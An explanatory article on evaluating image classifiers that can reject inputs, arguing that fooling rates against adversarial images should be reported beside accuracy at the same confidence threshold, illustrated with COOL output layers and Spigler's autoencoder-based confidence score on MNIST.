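# Reporting accuracy at acceptance thresholds beside fooling rates in classifiers that can reject inputs

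## What a rejection threshold does to accuracy and to attacks

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object, which it learns from labelled examples. An ordinary classifier must assign every picture to one of these classes, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe will still output a digit.

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. It gives each answer a confidence score, and the operator sets an acceptance threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier rejects the input, which in a hospital might then go to a doctor. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. They add that a higher threshold should lower the error rate among the accepted answers but will make the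 classifier reject more inputs.

A threshold also defends against some attacks, because an attacker now has to produce a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. But the same threshold rejects some ordinary inputs that the classifier would have got right. A 5% attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary inputs the classifier still answers correctly at that threshold.

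### From scores to a decision

Most deep networks end with one raw score per class. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With v_j for the raw score of class j, and K classes, Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give the standard formula:

p_j = exp(v_j) / [exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_K)]

Suppose a classifier gives three classes raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier picks the first class with confidence 0.936. That answer counts at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.99 the classifier rejects the input. If the first raw score rose from 5 to 7, the confidence would just pass 0.99 and the answer would count at both thresholds.

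Using the largest softmax output as the confidence is an old and still popular choice. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call it softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, and Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call it maximum softmax probability in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Let c(x) be the confidence on input x and t the threshold. The classifier accepts x if c(x) ≥ t and rejects it otherwise.

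Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the same top probability, 0.936, as scores of 5, 2 and 1. So high confidence means that one class scored well above the others, even if the image resembles none of them.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a classifier can be highly confident in its label for an image that looks nothing like that class. In one version of their experiment, they used a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran an evolutionary search that started from random noise. The search repeatedly changed an image at random, measured the classifier's confidence in each class, and kept the new image for any class where it scored higher than the best one so far. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images that look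 like static to a person but that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, and it did so for all ten digits.

A fooling image is an image people cannot recognise as anything, made so that a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images for a classifier of everyday objects, and Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) found in *SPOOF* that much newer networks are still vulnerable.

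The better-known kind of attack starts from a real picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted every pixel in test digits by a quarter of its range, up or down, whichever increased the classifier's error. People can still read the digits easily. One network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The two attacks call for different responses from the classifier. The correct label for an altered 7 is still 7. A fooling image belongs to none of the classes, so the only correct response is to reject it, which a classifier without a reject option cannot do.

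Goodfellow and colleagues also ran an early experiment that in effect measured fooling at a threshold. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, without searching for images that would fool it, and counted an error whenever the classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%.

### What to count

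Take N clean inputs, meaning ordinary test inputs that nobody has altered. Coverage is the share of them that the classifier accepts:

C(t) = (inputs with confidence ≥ t) / N

Selective accuracy is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets right:

S(t) = (correct answers with confidence ≥ t) / (inputs with confidence ≥ t)

Thresholded accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets right:

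A(t) = (correct answers with confidence ≥ t) / N

People probably confuse S and A because they have the same numerator, but their denominators differ, and A(t) = C(t) × S(t). The term "thresholded" comes from Spigler's *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017). Spigler argued that A should be reported with every fooling result, because otherwise a classifier that accepts nothing would look unbeatable.

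*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for errors. Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the classifier accepted it. Generalized risk is the probability, over all inputs, that an answer is both wrong and accepted. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted wants to know the selective risk, while someone judging the whole system before knowing which scans it will accept needs the generalized risk. Thresholded accuracy is the probability, over all inputs, that an answer is both correct and accepted, so it and generalized risk add up to coverage.

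For attacks, the unit is a trial: one attempt to fool a model into one target class from one random start. Each trial has a step cap, the largest number of updates or queries it may use before it counts as a failure. With M trials, the fooling rate is

F(t) = (trials that produce a fooling image with confidence ≥ t within the step cap) / M

Spigler adapted the test from *Fitted Learning* (2016) and ran 200 trials against each model, 20 for each digit, with a cap of 10,000 updates.

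### Ten inputs and five attacks

Suppose a classifier answers ten clean inputs. Eight answers are correct, with confidences 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.70. Two are wrong, with confidences 0.92 and 0.60. In five attack trials, the classifier outputs the target class, with confidences 0.999, 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.60.

| Threshold | Coverage | Thresholded accuracy | Selective accuracy | Fooling rate |
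|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 70% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 20% |

At 0.9 the classifier accepts eight inputs and gets seven right, which is 70% of ten and 87.5% of eight. At 0.99 it accepts four and gets all four right. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would see accuracy climb to 100% while the fooling rate fell to 20%. But the classifier has also stopped answering six inputs out of ten, and it had four of those six right. (One correct answer sits exactly on 0.99. Under a rule that demanded more than 0.99, thresholded accuracy would be 30%.)

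Raising the threshold cannot increase thresholded accuracy. If s < t, any answer with confidence of at least t also has confidence of at least s, so every correct answer accepted at t is also accepted at s. The denominator N doesn't change, so A(t) ≤ A(s). The same argument applies to the fooling rate, since an image accepted at 0.99 is also accepted at 0.9 and M doesn't change.

The argument holds only if both thresholds are applied to the same trials and the same classifier, with confidence computed the same way. With five fresh attacks at the higher threshold, the fooling rate could rise by chance alone. Published tables do not always meet these conditions. Spigler changed a parameter of one model's confidence score between the 90% and 99% tests on MNIST, so those two columns report results for different classifiers.

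Selective accuracy has no such guarantee in either direction, because its denominator shrinks along with its numerator. Raising the threshold removes some answers, and selective accuracy rises exactly when those answers were less accurate than the accepted answers as a whole, which is usually the case. In the example, though, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers selective accuracy from 88.9% (eight of nine correct) to 87.5% (seven of eight), because the only answer removed is the correct one at 0.70.

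In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied the threshold on five real image and text datasets. As coverage fell, average selective accuracy rose on all five, but it fell for some subgroups. On CelebA, a set of photographs where the task was to predict hair colour, selective accuracy fell for the group on which the classifier did worst, because its more confident answers for that group were more often wrong.

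An experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv shows how far apart the two accuracies can be. They devised a method that picks a threshold to meet a target error rate, and tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. For a target of 1% error, the network accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 99.1% of those right. Multiplying the two gives a thresholded accuracy of 77.8%, which is lower than the original 93.5% even though accuracy on the accepted images is higher.

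### How fast each rate falls

A(t) and F(t) need not fall together as the threshold rises. A(t) depends on how confident the classifier is when it is right about clean inputs, and F(t) depends on how much confidence an attack can produce within its step cap. In the example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.65 stops one attack and loses no correct answers. Raising it to 0.9 loses one correct answer and stops no more attacks. Going from 0.9 to 0.93 stops another attack without losing any correct answers, and going from 0.93 to 0.99 stops two more attacks but loses three correct answers. Testing only at 0.9 would miss that 0.93 is a better threshold in this example.

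Real models can differ at least this much, and a low fooling rate may come with a large loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues repeated their random-noise test with an RBF network, a type of model whose confidence drops with distance from a set of learned centres. Its error rate at the 0.5 cut-off was 0%, against 98.35% for the ordinary network. Elsewhere in the paper, however, a shallow RBF network has an average confidence of only 60.6% on clean digits. If more than about two thirds of the digits had reached 0.9, the average would have been higher, so that network's thresholded accuracy at 0.9 could not exceed roughly 67%. For the noise test, the paper reports the 0% error rate without an accuracy at the same cut-off.

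Comparing two models at one threshold is also partly a comparison of their confidence scales. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that confidence only has to rank inputs sensibly and need not be a true probability. Suppose the classifier in the example reported the square of each confidence. The ranking would be identical, and so would the available trade-offs between correct answers and successful attacks. Yet at a threshold of 0.9, thresholded accuracy would fall from 70% to 60% and the fooling rate from 80% to 60%. Rabanser and Papernot similarly point out that calibration, which adjusts confidences to match how often a model is right, does little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and coverage if it keeps the order of inputs. Such adjustments can still change a model's results considerably at a fixed threshold of 90%.

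### Why fooling images made confidence doubtful

Rejection by confidence was developed for selective classification, a line of work that goes back to Chow. Test inputs there usually come from the same source as the training examples, and the aim is to reject those the classifier would probably get wrong, such as a smudged digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and separates it from novelty rejection, which is for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A standard neural network learns to tell the classes apart but learns little about whether an input is typical of the training data. According to the paper, its outputs can therefore support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. A fooling image is a novel input that the classifier labels with high confidence.

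In open-set recognition, the test includes classes that were missing from training, and the system should reject them. A probability threshold can do this if an unknown input gets a low probability for every class. Bendale and Boult describe this as a natural hope, and their illustrations show that it holds for some unfamiliar inputs but not for fooling images. In one illustration, the network gives a real baseball a confidence of 0.94, a picture of rocks that it mistakes for a baseball 0.15, and a fooling image for the same class 1.0. The gap between the fooling image and the real example is larger for hammerhead sharks, where the real shark gets 0.57, an unfamiliar fish 0.25, and the fooling image 0.98. In both cases, any threshold that accepts the real example also accepts the fooling image.

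Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that part of the problem comes from the networks' architecture. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, under a mild condition on the network's weights, the top raw score's lead over the rest keeps growing, and softmax turns that lead into a confidence that approaches 1. So for every threshold below 1, there are inputs far from the training data whose confidence exceeds it, and Hein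 and colleagues note that a reject option will not detect them.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. But Nguyen and colleagues had already found fooling images within those bounds that a network classified with 99.99% confidence.

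## The 2016 digit test: one threshold and ordinary accuracy

The fooling test that Spigler adapted comes from *Fitted Learning* (2016), by Navid Kardan and Kenneth Stanley of the University of Central Florida. They presented a shorter version at a conference in 2017 as *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks*. They blamed fooling on overgeneralization, meaning that a classifier extends its classes to inputs far from its training data. Their example is a classifier that tells apples from watermelons by weight. If it learns to label everything above 2.75 kg a watermelon, it will give a 50 kg fruit the same label, although no such fruit is likely to exist.

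Kardan and Stanley left the training data alone and changed the network's output layer. The obvious alternative was to add a class for "none of these", but they thought good examples for such a class would be hard to generate, and that it would usually have to be so large that it swamped the real classes.

### Several units for each class

An ordinary digit classifier has ten output units, one for each digit. The competitive overcomplete output layer, or COOL, has several units for each digit. Kardan and Stanley call the number of units per class the degree of overcompleteness, ω. They used ω = 10 in the digit test, so the COOL network had 100 output units. One softmax covers all 100, so their outputs add up to 1.

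When a training image shows a 7, each of the ten "7" units has a target of 1/10 and the other 90 units have a target of 0. At test time the network multiplies each output by ω, so that a unit exactly on target counts as 1. It then multiplies together the scaled outputs for each class. If y_1 to y_ω are the outputs of one class's units, the confidence in that class is

c = [min(ωy_1, 1) × min(ωy_2, 1) × … × min(ωy_ω, 1)]^s

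The exponent s is a setting called softness, which was 1 in the digit test. (The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min". But then no factor could fall below 1, so "min" must be what Kardan and Stanley meant.)

The product is high only when the units agree. Suppose nine of the "7" units output 0.11 each and the tenth outputs 0.01. A network that summed these outputs would have a confidence of 1 that the image shows a 7. COOL instead multiplies each output by 10 and caps it at 1, so the nine become 1, the tenth becomes 0.1, and their product gives a confidence of 0.1.

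All ten units were trained on the same digits with the same target, but Kardan and Stanley argue that competition makes them give different outputs for a fooling image. Softmax outputs share a fixed total, so near a training example one unit's output can rise only if others fall. The units also start from different random weights, and the competition stops them from converging on the same weights. The targets push all ten outputs towards 1/10 on the training digits, but nothing does so far from those digits, where the units will probably split the total unevenly. Kardan (2019), in *Towards More Reliable Neural Network Learning Models*, describes COOL as several classifiers trained together in one output layer, whose consensus gives the prediction.

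Kardan and Stanley illustrated this with 1,258 points on two concentric circles. The network had to tell which circle each point came from. An ordinary network drew a border between the circles and was confident nearly everywhere else, including the empty middle. COOL was confident only in a band around each circle. When they removed the softmax, and with it the competition, the units converged and the network overgeneralized again. COOL also overgeneralized more with two units per class than with ten, and with one it is an ordinary network. Deeper networks were sometimes confident in part of the empty middle.

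### What the product does to a threshold

With ten units and a softness of 1, a confidence of 0.99 requires the scaled outputs to have a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) of 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999. A confidence of 0.90 requires about 0.990.

This makes COOL's scale stricter than an ordinary one. Let P be the sum of the ten outputs for a class, which is the closest thing COOL has to an ordinary softmax probability. The ten scaled outputs have an average of exactly P. A geometric mean never exceeds the average, and the cap can only lower it, so c ≤ P^10. COOL reaches that limit only when the ten units split P evenly:

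| Sum of the class's ten outputs | Highest possible COOL confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 |

At a threshold of 0.99, an ordinary network accepts a clean 7 if it gives that digit a probability of 0.99, but a COOL network whose "7" units add up to 0.99 rejects it. *Fool the COOL*, a later conference paper on recognising targets in radar images, also describes COOL's confidence as varying more than a softmax output. The same 99% threshold is therefore stricter for COOL, on clean digits as well as attacks.

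Changing the softness can raise or lower the network's confidences. Kardan and Stanley suggest choosing it so that average confidence matches accuracy. If a network has an average confidence of 0.9 on validation images but gets only 70% of them right, a softness of 3.385 would lower 0.9 to the right level, because 0.9^3.385 is about 0.7. A softness below 1 raises every confidence. At 0.1, with ten units, the confidence would be the geometric mean, and a product of about 0.904 would be enough to pass 0.99. Softness never changes which class has the highest confidence, so it does not affect the network's ordinary accuracy.

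### The fooling generator network

Nguyen and colleagues had searched for fooling images directly. Kardan and Stanley instead trained a second network, which they called a fooling generator network, to produce them. It passes a 28 × 28 image of random noise through a single fully connected layer, in which every output pixel depends on every input pixel. The output is another 28 × 28 image, which goes to the classifier.

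A generator g turns noise z into an input for the classifier f. The attack minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, between f(g(z)) and the output that would mean "this is the target digit". It keeps z and f fixed and changes only the generator's weights, of which there are more than 600,000. Each update moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Finding that direction requires access to the inside of the classifier, whereas the evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues needed only its confidence scores.

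The generator's output function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attack needs no separate rule to keep the image valid. Kardan and Stanley suggest that a generator built from convolutional layers, which work on small patches of an image, would produce more natural-looking pictures. They tried generators with several layers, but the single-layer generator was the fastest.

The test compared two convolutional networks trained on 50,000 MNIST digits. They differed only in the output layer, which had 10 units in the plain network and 100 in COOL. Each network was tested with 20 trials for each of the ten digits. A trial succeeded if it pushed the network's confidence above 99% within 10,000 updates of the generator.

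Against COOL, the generator learned from the errors of the target class's separate units, not from their product. An image that brought all ten units to 1/10 would also maximise the product, so both objectives had the same optimum. But unlike an adaptive attack, the generator did not directly optimise the score used to judge its success.

### Results

| | Plain network | COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate at 99% confidence | 100% | 47% |
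| Average updates needed | under 13 | over 5,000 |
| Accuracy with no threshold | 99.14% | 99.18% |

The 47% corresponds to 94 successes in 200 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 40% to 54%, so luck in the trials cannot explain the gap between the two networks. That range does not show how a second, newly trained COOL network would have done, and the rates Spigler later measured were very different. The figure of over 5,000 updates depends on whether it includes the 106 trials that failed.

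The plain network confidently classified unaltered random noise as an 8 more than 60% of the time, so fooling it often took no attack. COOL never made this mistake. Kardan and Stanley based their networks on LeNet-5, an early digit classifier. A LeNet was still easy to fool in 2025, when Gupta and colleagues produced fooling images for all ten digits.

COOL's stricter scale probably does not account for the whole difference. A fairer comparison might hold the plain network to 0.999, since COOL needs at least that much of the softmax total to reach 0.99. But the attack pushed the plain network past 0.99 in fewer than 13 updates on average, which left nearly 10,000 more updates to raise its confidence further. Nguyen and colleagues had already reached 99.99% confidence on digits with a cruder search. The plain network would probably have failed at 0.999 too, and the disagreement between COOL's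 units probably gave some real protection.

### The accuracy that is missing

COOL's accuracy was 0.04 percentage points higher, a difference of four images in a test set of 10,000. This doesn't show that the protection came without a loss of accuracy, because Kardan and Stanley didn't apply the threshold when they measured accuracy. They counted an answer as correct whenever the right digit had the highest confidence, however low that confidence was. A clean 7 that COOL labelled "7" with a confidence of 0.3 counted towards the 99.18%, even though a fooling image with the same confidence counted as a failed attack.

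The paper reports the fooling rate at a 99% threshold, F(0.99), next to ordinary accuracy, A(0). It does not report thresholded accuracy, A(0.99), for either COOL or the plain network. Thresholded accuracy cannot rise with the threshold, so A(0.99) for COOL was at most 99.18%, but the published figures don't rule out any lower value. In Spigler's retest, a similar COOL network had an A(0.99) of 93.54%.

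The ordinary accuracy does not change with softness, so it is a poor guide to how many clean digits the network rejects. If Kardan and Stanley had set softness to 1,000, an image would have needed a product of about 0.99999 to pass the 99% threshold. The fooling rate would almost certainly have dropped, perhaps to zero. The network would also have rejected many more clean digits, perhaps nearly all of them, but its reported accuracy would still have been 99.18%.

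In another experiment in the same paper, Kardan and Stanley measured accuracy at a threshold. They trained ten separate networks, each on a single digit, with one image of random noise as the only counterexample. Each test image went to all ten, and the network with the highest output decided the answer. COOL, here with 80 units per class, got 75.7% right, and ordinary networks got 60%. Kardan and Stanley cautioned that this accuracy is a poor guide to how large the outputs are, because it depends only on which output is highest. So they also measured accuracy and rejection at a threshold of 0.5, counting an answer as correct only if its output reached the threshold. The ordinary networks correctly rejected almost nothing, while COOL's rejection rate was about 60% once its accuracy had levelled off. The same caution applies to the fooling test, where they reported accuracy only without a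 threshold.

They thought a well-fitted model should not be very sensitive to the choice of threshold. If COOL had met that standard, A(0.99) would have been close to 99.18% and leaving it out would have mattered little. Checking this requires accuracies on clean digits at two or more thresholds. There is also reason to doubt it for COOL, because multiplying ten outputs turns small shortfalls into large ones. If a digit's ten units add up to 0.99, it passes the 0.90 threshold when the total is split evenly among them, but fails the 0.99 threshold however the total is split.

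Kardan and Stanley preferred to measure rejection without a threshold, using a test they called separable concept learning. They trained five networks on two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and took the highest output across all five as the answer. The network trained on 0 and 1 must give low outputs for a 7, which was not in its training data, or it may outscore the network trained on 7s. COOL improved the recognition rate of convolutional networks by about 13% over ten runs. Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, used the test again with a different kind of model and still listed the absence of a threshold among the test's advantages.

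Separable concept learning penalises a network that is too confident about unfamiliar digits or too unsure about its own. But it involves no attacker, and because its result depends only on which output is highest, it cannot show how many clean digits would pass a 99% threshold.

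## The 2017 retest: accuracy and fooling at 90% and 99%

Spigler counted those digits in 2017. He reused the attack from *Fitted Learning*, with the same number of trials and step cap, but added a second threshold of 90% and reported accuracy at the threshold beside every fooling rate. He also tested an alternative to COOL whose confidence depends on how well an attached network can reproduce the image. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2019.

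### The classifier that accepts nothing

Spigler's argument for thresholded accuracy starts from a trivial defence, which is to multiply all of a digit classifier's confidences by 0.89. No input can then reach 0.9, so at a 90% threshold every attack fails and the fooling rate is 0%. Ordinary accuracy stays the same, at 99.3% for example, because the multiplication doesn't change which digit has the highest confidence. But the classifier also rejects every clean digit, so its thresholded accuracy is 0%. A reader who saw only the fooling rate and ordinary accuracy would miss this and think the defence was perfect.

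Selective accuracy exposes the trick less well than thresholded accuracy does. If the classifier accepts nothing, selective accuracy is zero divided by zero. If it accepts one easy digit out of 10,000 and gets it right, selective accuracy is 100%, while thresholded accuracy is 0.01%.

Thresholded accuracy, A(t), does not distinguish a rejected digit from a confidently misread one. Ordinary accuracy, A(0), helps because, if only the threshold changes, A(0) − A(t) is the share of inputs that the classifier got right but rejected.

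### A confidence score from reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, using an encoder to turn the image into an internal code and a decoder to turn the code back into an image. A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover the original image from a corrupted one. Spigler corrupted the digits with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. He attached the decoder to the classifier's last hidden layer, so the classifier and the autoencoder shared most of their weights.

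Such a network should reproduce a familiar image well and an unfamiliar one badly. Let r(x) be the reconstruction of image x, and D the number of pixels, which is 784 for MNIST. Spigler's score is

c̃(x) = exp(−(α/D) × ‖r(x) − x‖) × Γ(x)

Here ‖r(x) − x‖ is the reconstruction error, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the input x and its reconstruction r(x). Γ(x) is a correction between 0 and 1, explained below. The system multiplies all the softmax outputs by c̃(x), and the largest product is the confidence that must reach the threshold. Since c̃(x) never exceeds 1, it cannot raise the classifier's confidence. Spigler describes this as an implicit reject option, though he did not design the score to estimate a probability.

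The setting α controls how fast confidence falls as the error grows. It was 20 for the 90% test on MNIST. If the softmax output and Γ are both 1, an image passes that test when its error is at most about 4.1, or a typical difference of 0.15 per pixel. Doubling α would halve the permitted error. Setting α to zero would switch off this part of the score, and a very large α would make the system reject nearly everything.

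α scales all ten outputs equally, whatever its value, so ordinary accuracy stays the same. Like COOL's softness, α can therefore produce a low fooling rate while causing a loss of accuracy that is visible only in thresholded accuracy.

### Why the score needs a curvature term

The theory behind the score comes from Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. Let p(x) be the density of the data, which is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. Alain and Bengio proved that, for weak noise of variance σ², the best possible denoising autoencoder satisfies

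r(x) − x ≈ σ² × gradient of log p(x)

The reconstruction thus moves the input in the direction where the density rises fastest, and the error is small wherever the density is level, as it is at a peak, where typical examples lie. But *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) points out that the error can also be small at a minimum or a saddle point (a peak in some directions and a minimum in others). A small error alone therefore does not distinguish a typical digit from an input in the gap between two kinds of digit.

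A one-dimensional example shows how to separate the two. Suppose each input is a single number, and the data form two equal bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With noise of 0.2, the formula gives these reconstructions:

| Input | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.145 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 | 0.916 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 1.084 |

The inputs 0 and 1 both have almost no error, although the density at 0 is only about a quarter of its peak value. Reconstruction moves inputs near 1 closer together but spreads inputs near 0 further apart, because it pulls each of those towards its own cluster.

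The slope of r therefore carries the missing information. Alain and Bengio proved, for a close relative of the denoising autoencoder, that the slope minus 1 is approximately σ² times the second derivative of log p. That derivative, the curvature, is negative at a peak and positive at a minimum. Spigler averages the slope minus 1 over all the pixels:

γ(x) = (1/D) × Σ (∂r_i/∂x_i − 1)

If γ(x) is zero or negative, Γ(x) = 1 and the score is unaffected. If γ(x) is positive, Γ(x) = exp(−βγ(x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, γ is 0.48 at the input 0. With β = 10, Spigler's value for MNIST, Γ is about 0.008, so the confidence drops sharply. At the input 1, γ is −0.16, so there is no penalty.

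Averaging over 784 pixels makes the check weaker for images than for single numbers. Suppose an image lies between two styles of digit, at a minimum in that direction and at a peak in all the others. Its average curvature can easily be negative, and then Γ has no effect. So the term can remove minima, but only some saddle points.

Spigler first tried the system on points from three rings in a plane. The ordinary classifier divided the whole plane among the three classes, while the new system was confident only near the rings. He thought minima and saddle points might be a limited problem if more complex data behaved the same way.

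### Handwritten digits

For the MNIST test, all three models used the same convolutional layers and trained for 100 passes through the data. COOL had ten output units per digit, as in 2016.

| | Plain network | COOL | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 99.35% | 99.33% | 98.98% |
| Thresholded accuracy at 90% | 99.23% | 98.1% | 98.11% |
| Fooling rate at 90% | 100% | 34.5% | 0% |
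| Average updates needed at 90% | 63.5 | 238.8 | – |
| Thresholded accuracy at 99% | 99% | 93.54% | 96.8% |
| Fooling rate at 99% | 99% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Average updates needed at 99% | 187.1 | 313.4 | – |

Without a threshold, COOL and the plain network differed by only two correct digits in 10,000, but at the 99% threshold the plain network had about 550 more correct digits than COOL. COOL classified 9,933 digits correctly but accepted only 9,354 of them at 99%, so it rejected 579 correct answers. The plain network rejected about 35 correct answers and the autoencoder 218.

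Selective accuracy would not have revealed it either. COOL misclassified only 67 digits, so even if it had accepted all of them, more than 99% of its accepted answers would have been correct.

Raising COOL's acceptance threshold from 90% to 99% cuts its fooling rate from 34.5% to 4.5%, or from 69 successful trials to 9. This nearly eightfold improvement comes with a drop in thresholded accuracy from 98.1% to 93.54%, as COOL rejects another 456 clean digits. The size of that drop fits COOL's stricter confidence scale.

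The average numbers of updates must come from successful trials only, because counting the 191 failures at the 99% threshold as 10,000 updates each would have put COOL's average above 9,500. The nine successes averaged 313.4 updates, or about 2,800 in total, so none of them can have taken longer than that. A cap of 3,000 updates would therefore have given the same 4.5% fooling rate.

At the 90% threshold, COOL and the autoencoder provide the most informative comparison because their thresholded accuracies on 10,000 digits are nearly equal, at 98.1% and 98.11%. The attack fooled COOL in 69 of 200 trials and the autoencoder in none. Since the two models accept almost the same number of correct answers, greater strictness on clean digits cannot explain the difference in fooling.

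Luck in the trials also can't explain the difference. If the trials were independent, 0 out of 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and 69 out of 200 with a rate between 28% and 41%. They are probably not quite independent, since some digits are harder to imitate than others. In *Fitted Learning*, for example, all 20 attacks on COOL failed for the digit 1. This dependence widens the ranges somewhat, but hardly enough to make them overlap.

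At the 99% threshold, the autoencoder was 3.26 percentage points more accurate than COOL, and no attacks on it succeeded, while nine succeeded against COOL. A second version of the autoencoder, whose decoder had its own weights, did slightly better at 90%, with 98.41% accuracy and again no successful attacks.

Spigler concluded that the autoencoder "outperformed the other two at both thresholds". This is true of COOL on MNIST, although at 90% the autoencoder's only advantage is its lower fooling rate. Compared with the plain network, the autoencoder did better only on fooling. The plain network accepted 112 more correct answers at 90% and about 220 more at 99%, so anyone who expected no attacks would prefer it. But its fooling rates were 99% and 100%, so most people worried about fooling images would still choose the autoencoder.

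### How much a zero proves

The 0% fooling rate depends on the attack as well as the model. The generator searched for images that raised the classifier's softmax output and did not use c̃(x), so the search was not directed towards images that the autoencoder reproduces well. Such images may exist, because Alain and Bengio's result assumes weak noise and an ideal autoencoder. Spigler's noise was a fifth of the pixel range, and a real network gets little or no training on inputs far from the data.

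Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found images of this kind. They first proved that a linear autoencoder can reproduce some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data. Then they trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with an internal code of two numbers, so they could map the reconstruction error over the possible codes and look for low error where there were no digits.

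One of the images they decoded had some features of the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reproduced training digit had an error of 8.47. Any error threshold that accepted even one training digit would also have accepted this image.

The problem did not appear for every choice of digits or every set of starting weights. Bouman and Heskes also used an ordinary autoencoder, without Spigler's noise or curvature term, so their result does not show that his system would have failed.

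Noise alone may not help much, though. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained autoencoders on the same three digits and used the error to pick out the other seven. Training with noise improved detection only slightly. The digit 1 had a small error even though the autoencoder was never trained on it, probably because it lies in a region between the digits that the network had learned to reproduce.

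### Familiar digits with large errors

Yamaç and colleagues describe how autoencoders can also lose details of valid inputs, which gives those inputs large errors. In a system like Spigler's, this would lower thresholded accuracy. It may explain some of the 218 digits that his autoencoder classified correctly but rejected at 99%, although a digit can also be rejected because its softmax output was already below 0.99.

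One cause is an internal code that is too small. When Yamaç and colleagues enlarged the code from two numbers to nine, the chance that an unfamiliar digit had a larger error than a familiar one rose from about 87% to 89%. But an autoencoder with a large code may learn to reproduce unfamiliar images too. Choosing α involves a similar compromise, since a smaller α would let more familiar digits through but might also let some attacks succeed.

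### When neither model dominates

One model dominates another at a threshold if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so choosing between them doesn't require weighing accuracy against fooling rate. The autoencoder dominates COOL at both thresholds, though its accuracy lead at 90% is only one digit in 10,000.

Choosing between the plain network and COOL does require that decision. At 99%, the plain network has a thresholded accuracy of 99% and a fooling rate of 99%, while COOL has 93.54% and 4.5%, so neither is better on both measures. A report that gave only fooling rates would favour COOL, and one that gave only thresholded accuracies would favour the plain network by about 5.5 percentage points. Neither the plain network nor the autoencoder is better on both measures either, but their accuracies differ by only 2.2 points.

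At some threshold above 99%, the plain network's accuracy would fall to the autoencoder's 96.8%. The figures also don't show whether its fooling rate would by then be much lower or still close to 100%.

At the 99% threshold, the choice between the plain network and the autoencoder depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are attacks, and they succeed as often as in Spigler's trials, the plain network accepts about 218 more correct answers than the autoencoder but lets through about 99 fooling images. Ignoring ordinary mistakes, the plain network is the better choice only if one fooling image does less harm than losing about two correct answers. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that figure rises to about 22.

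## Why one model scored 47%, 4.5% and 95.5%

The case for COOL over the plain network depends heavily on COOL's fooling rate of 4.5% at the 99% threshold. But Kardan and Stanley had reported 47% with the same threshold, number of trials and step cap. To look for the cause of the difference, Spigler trained another version of COOL and got 95.5%. He also tried stronger attacks and a more heavily constrained autoencoder.

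### Changing the hidden units

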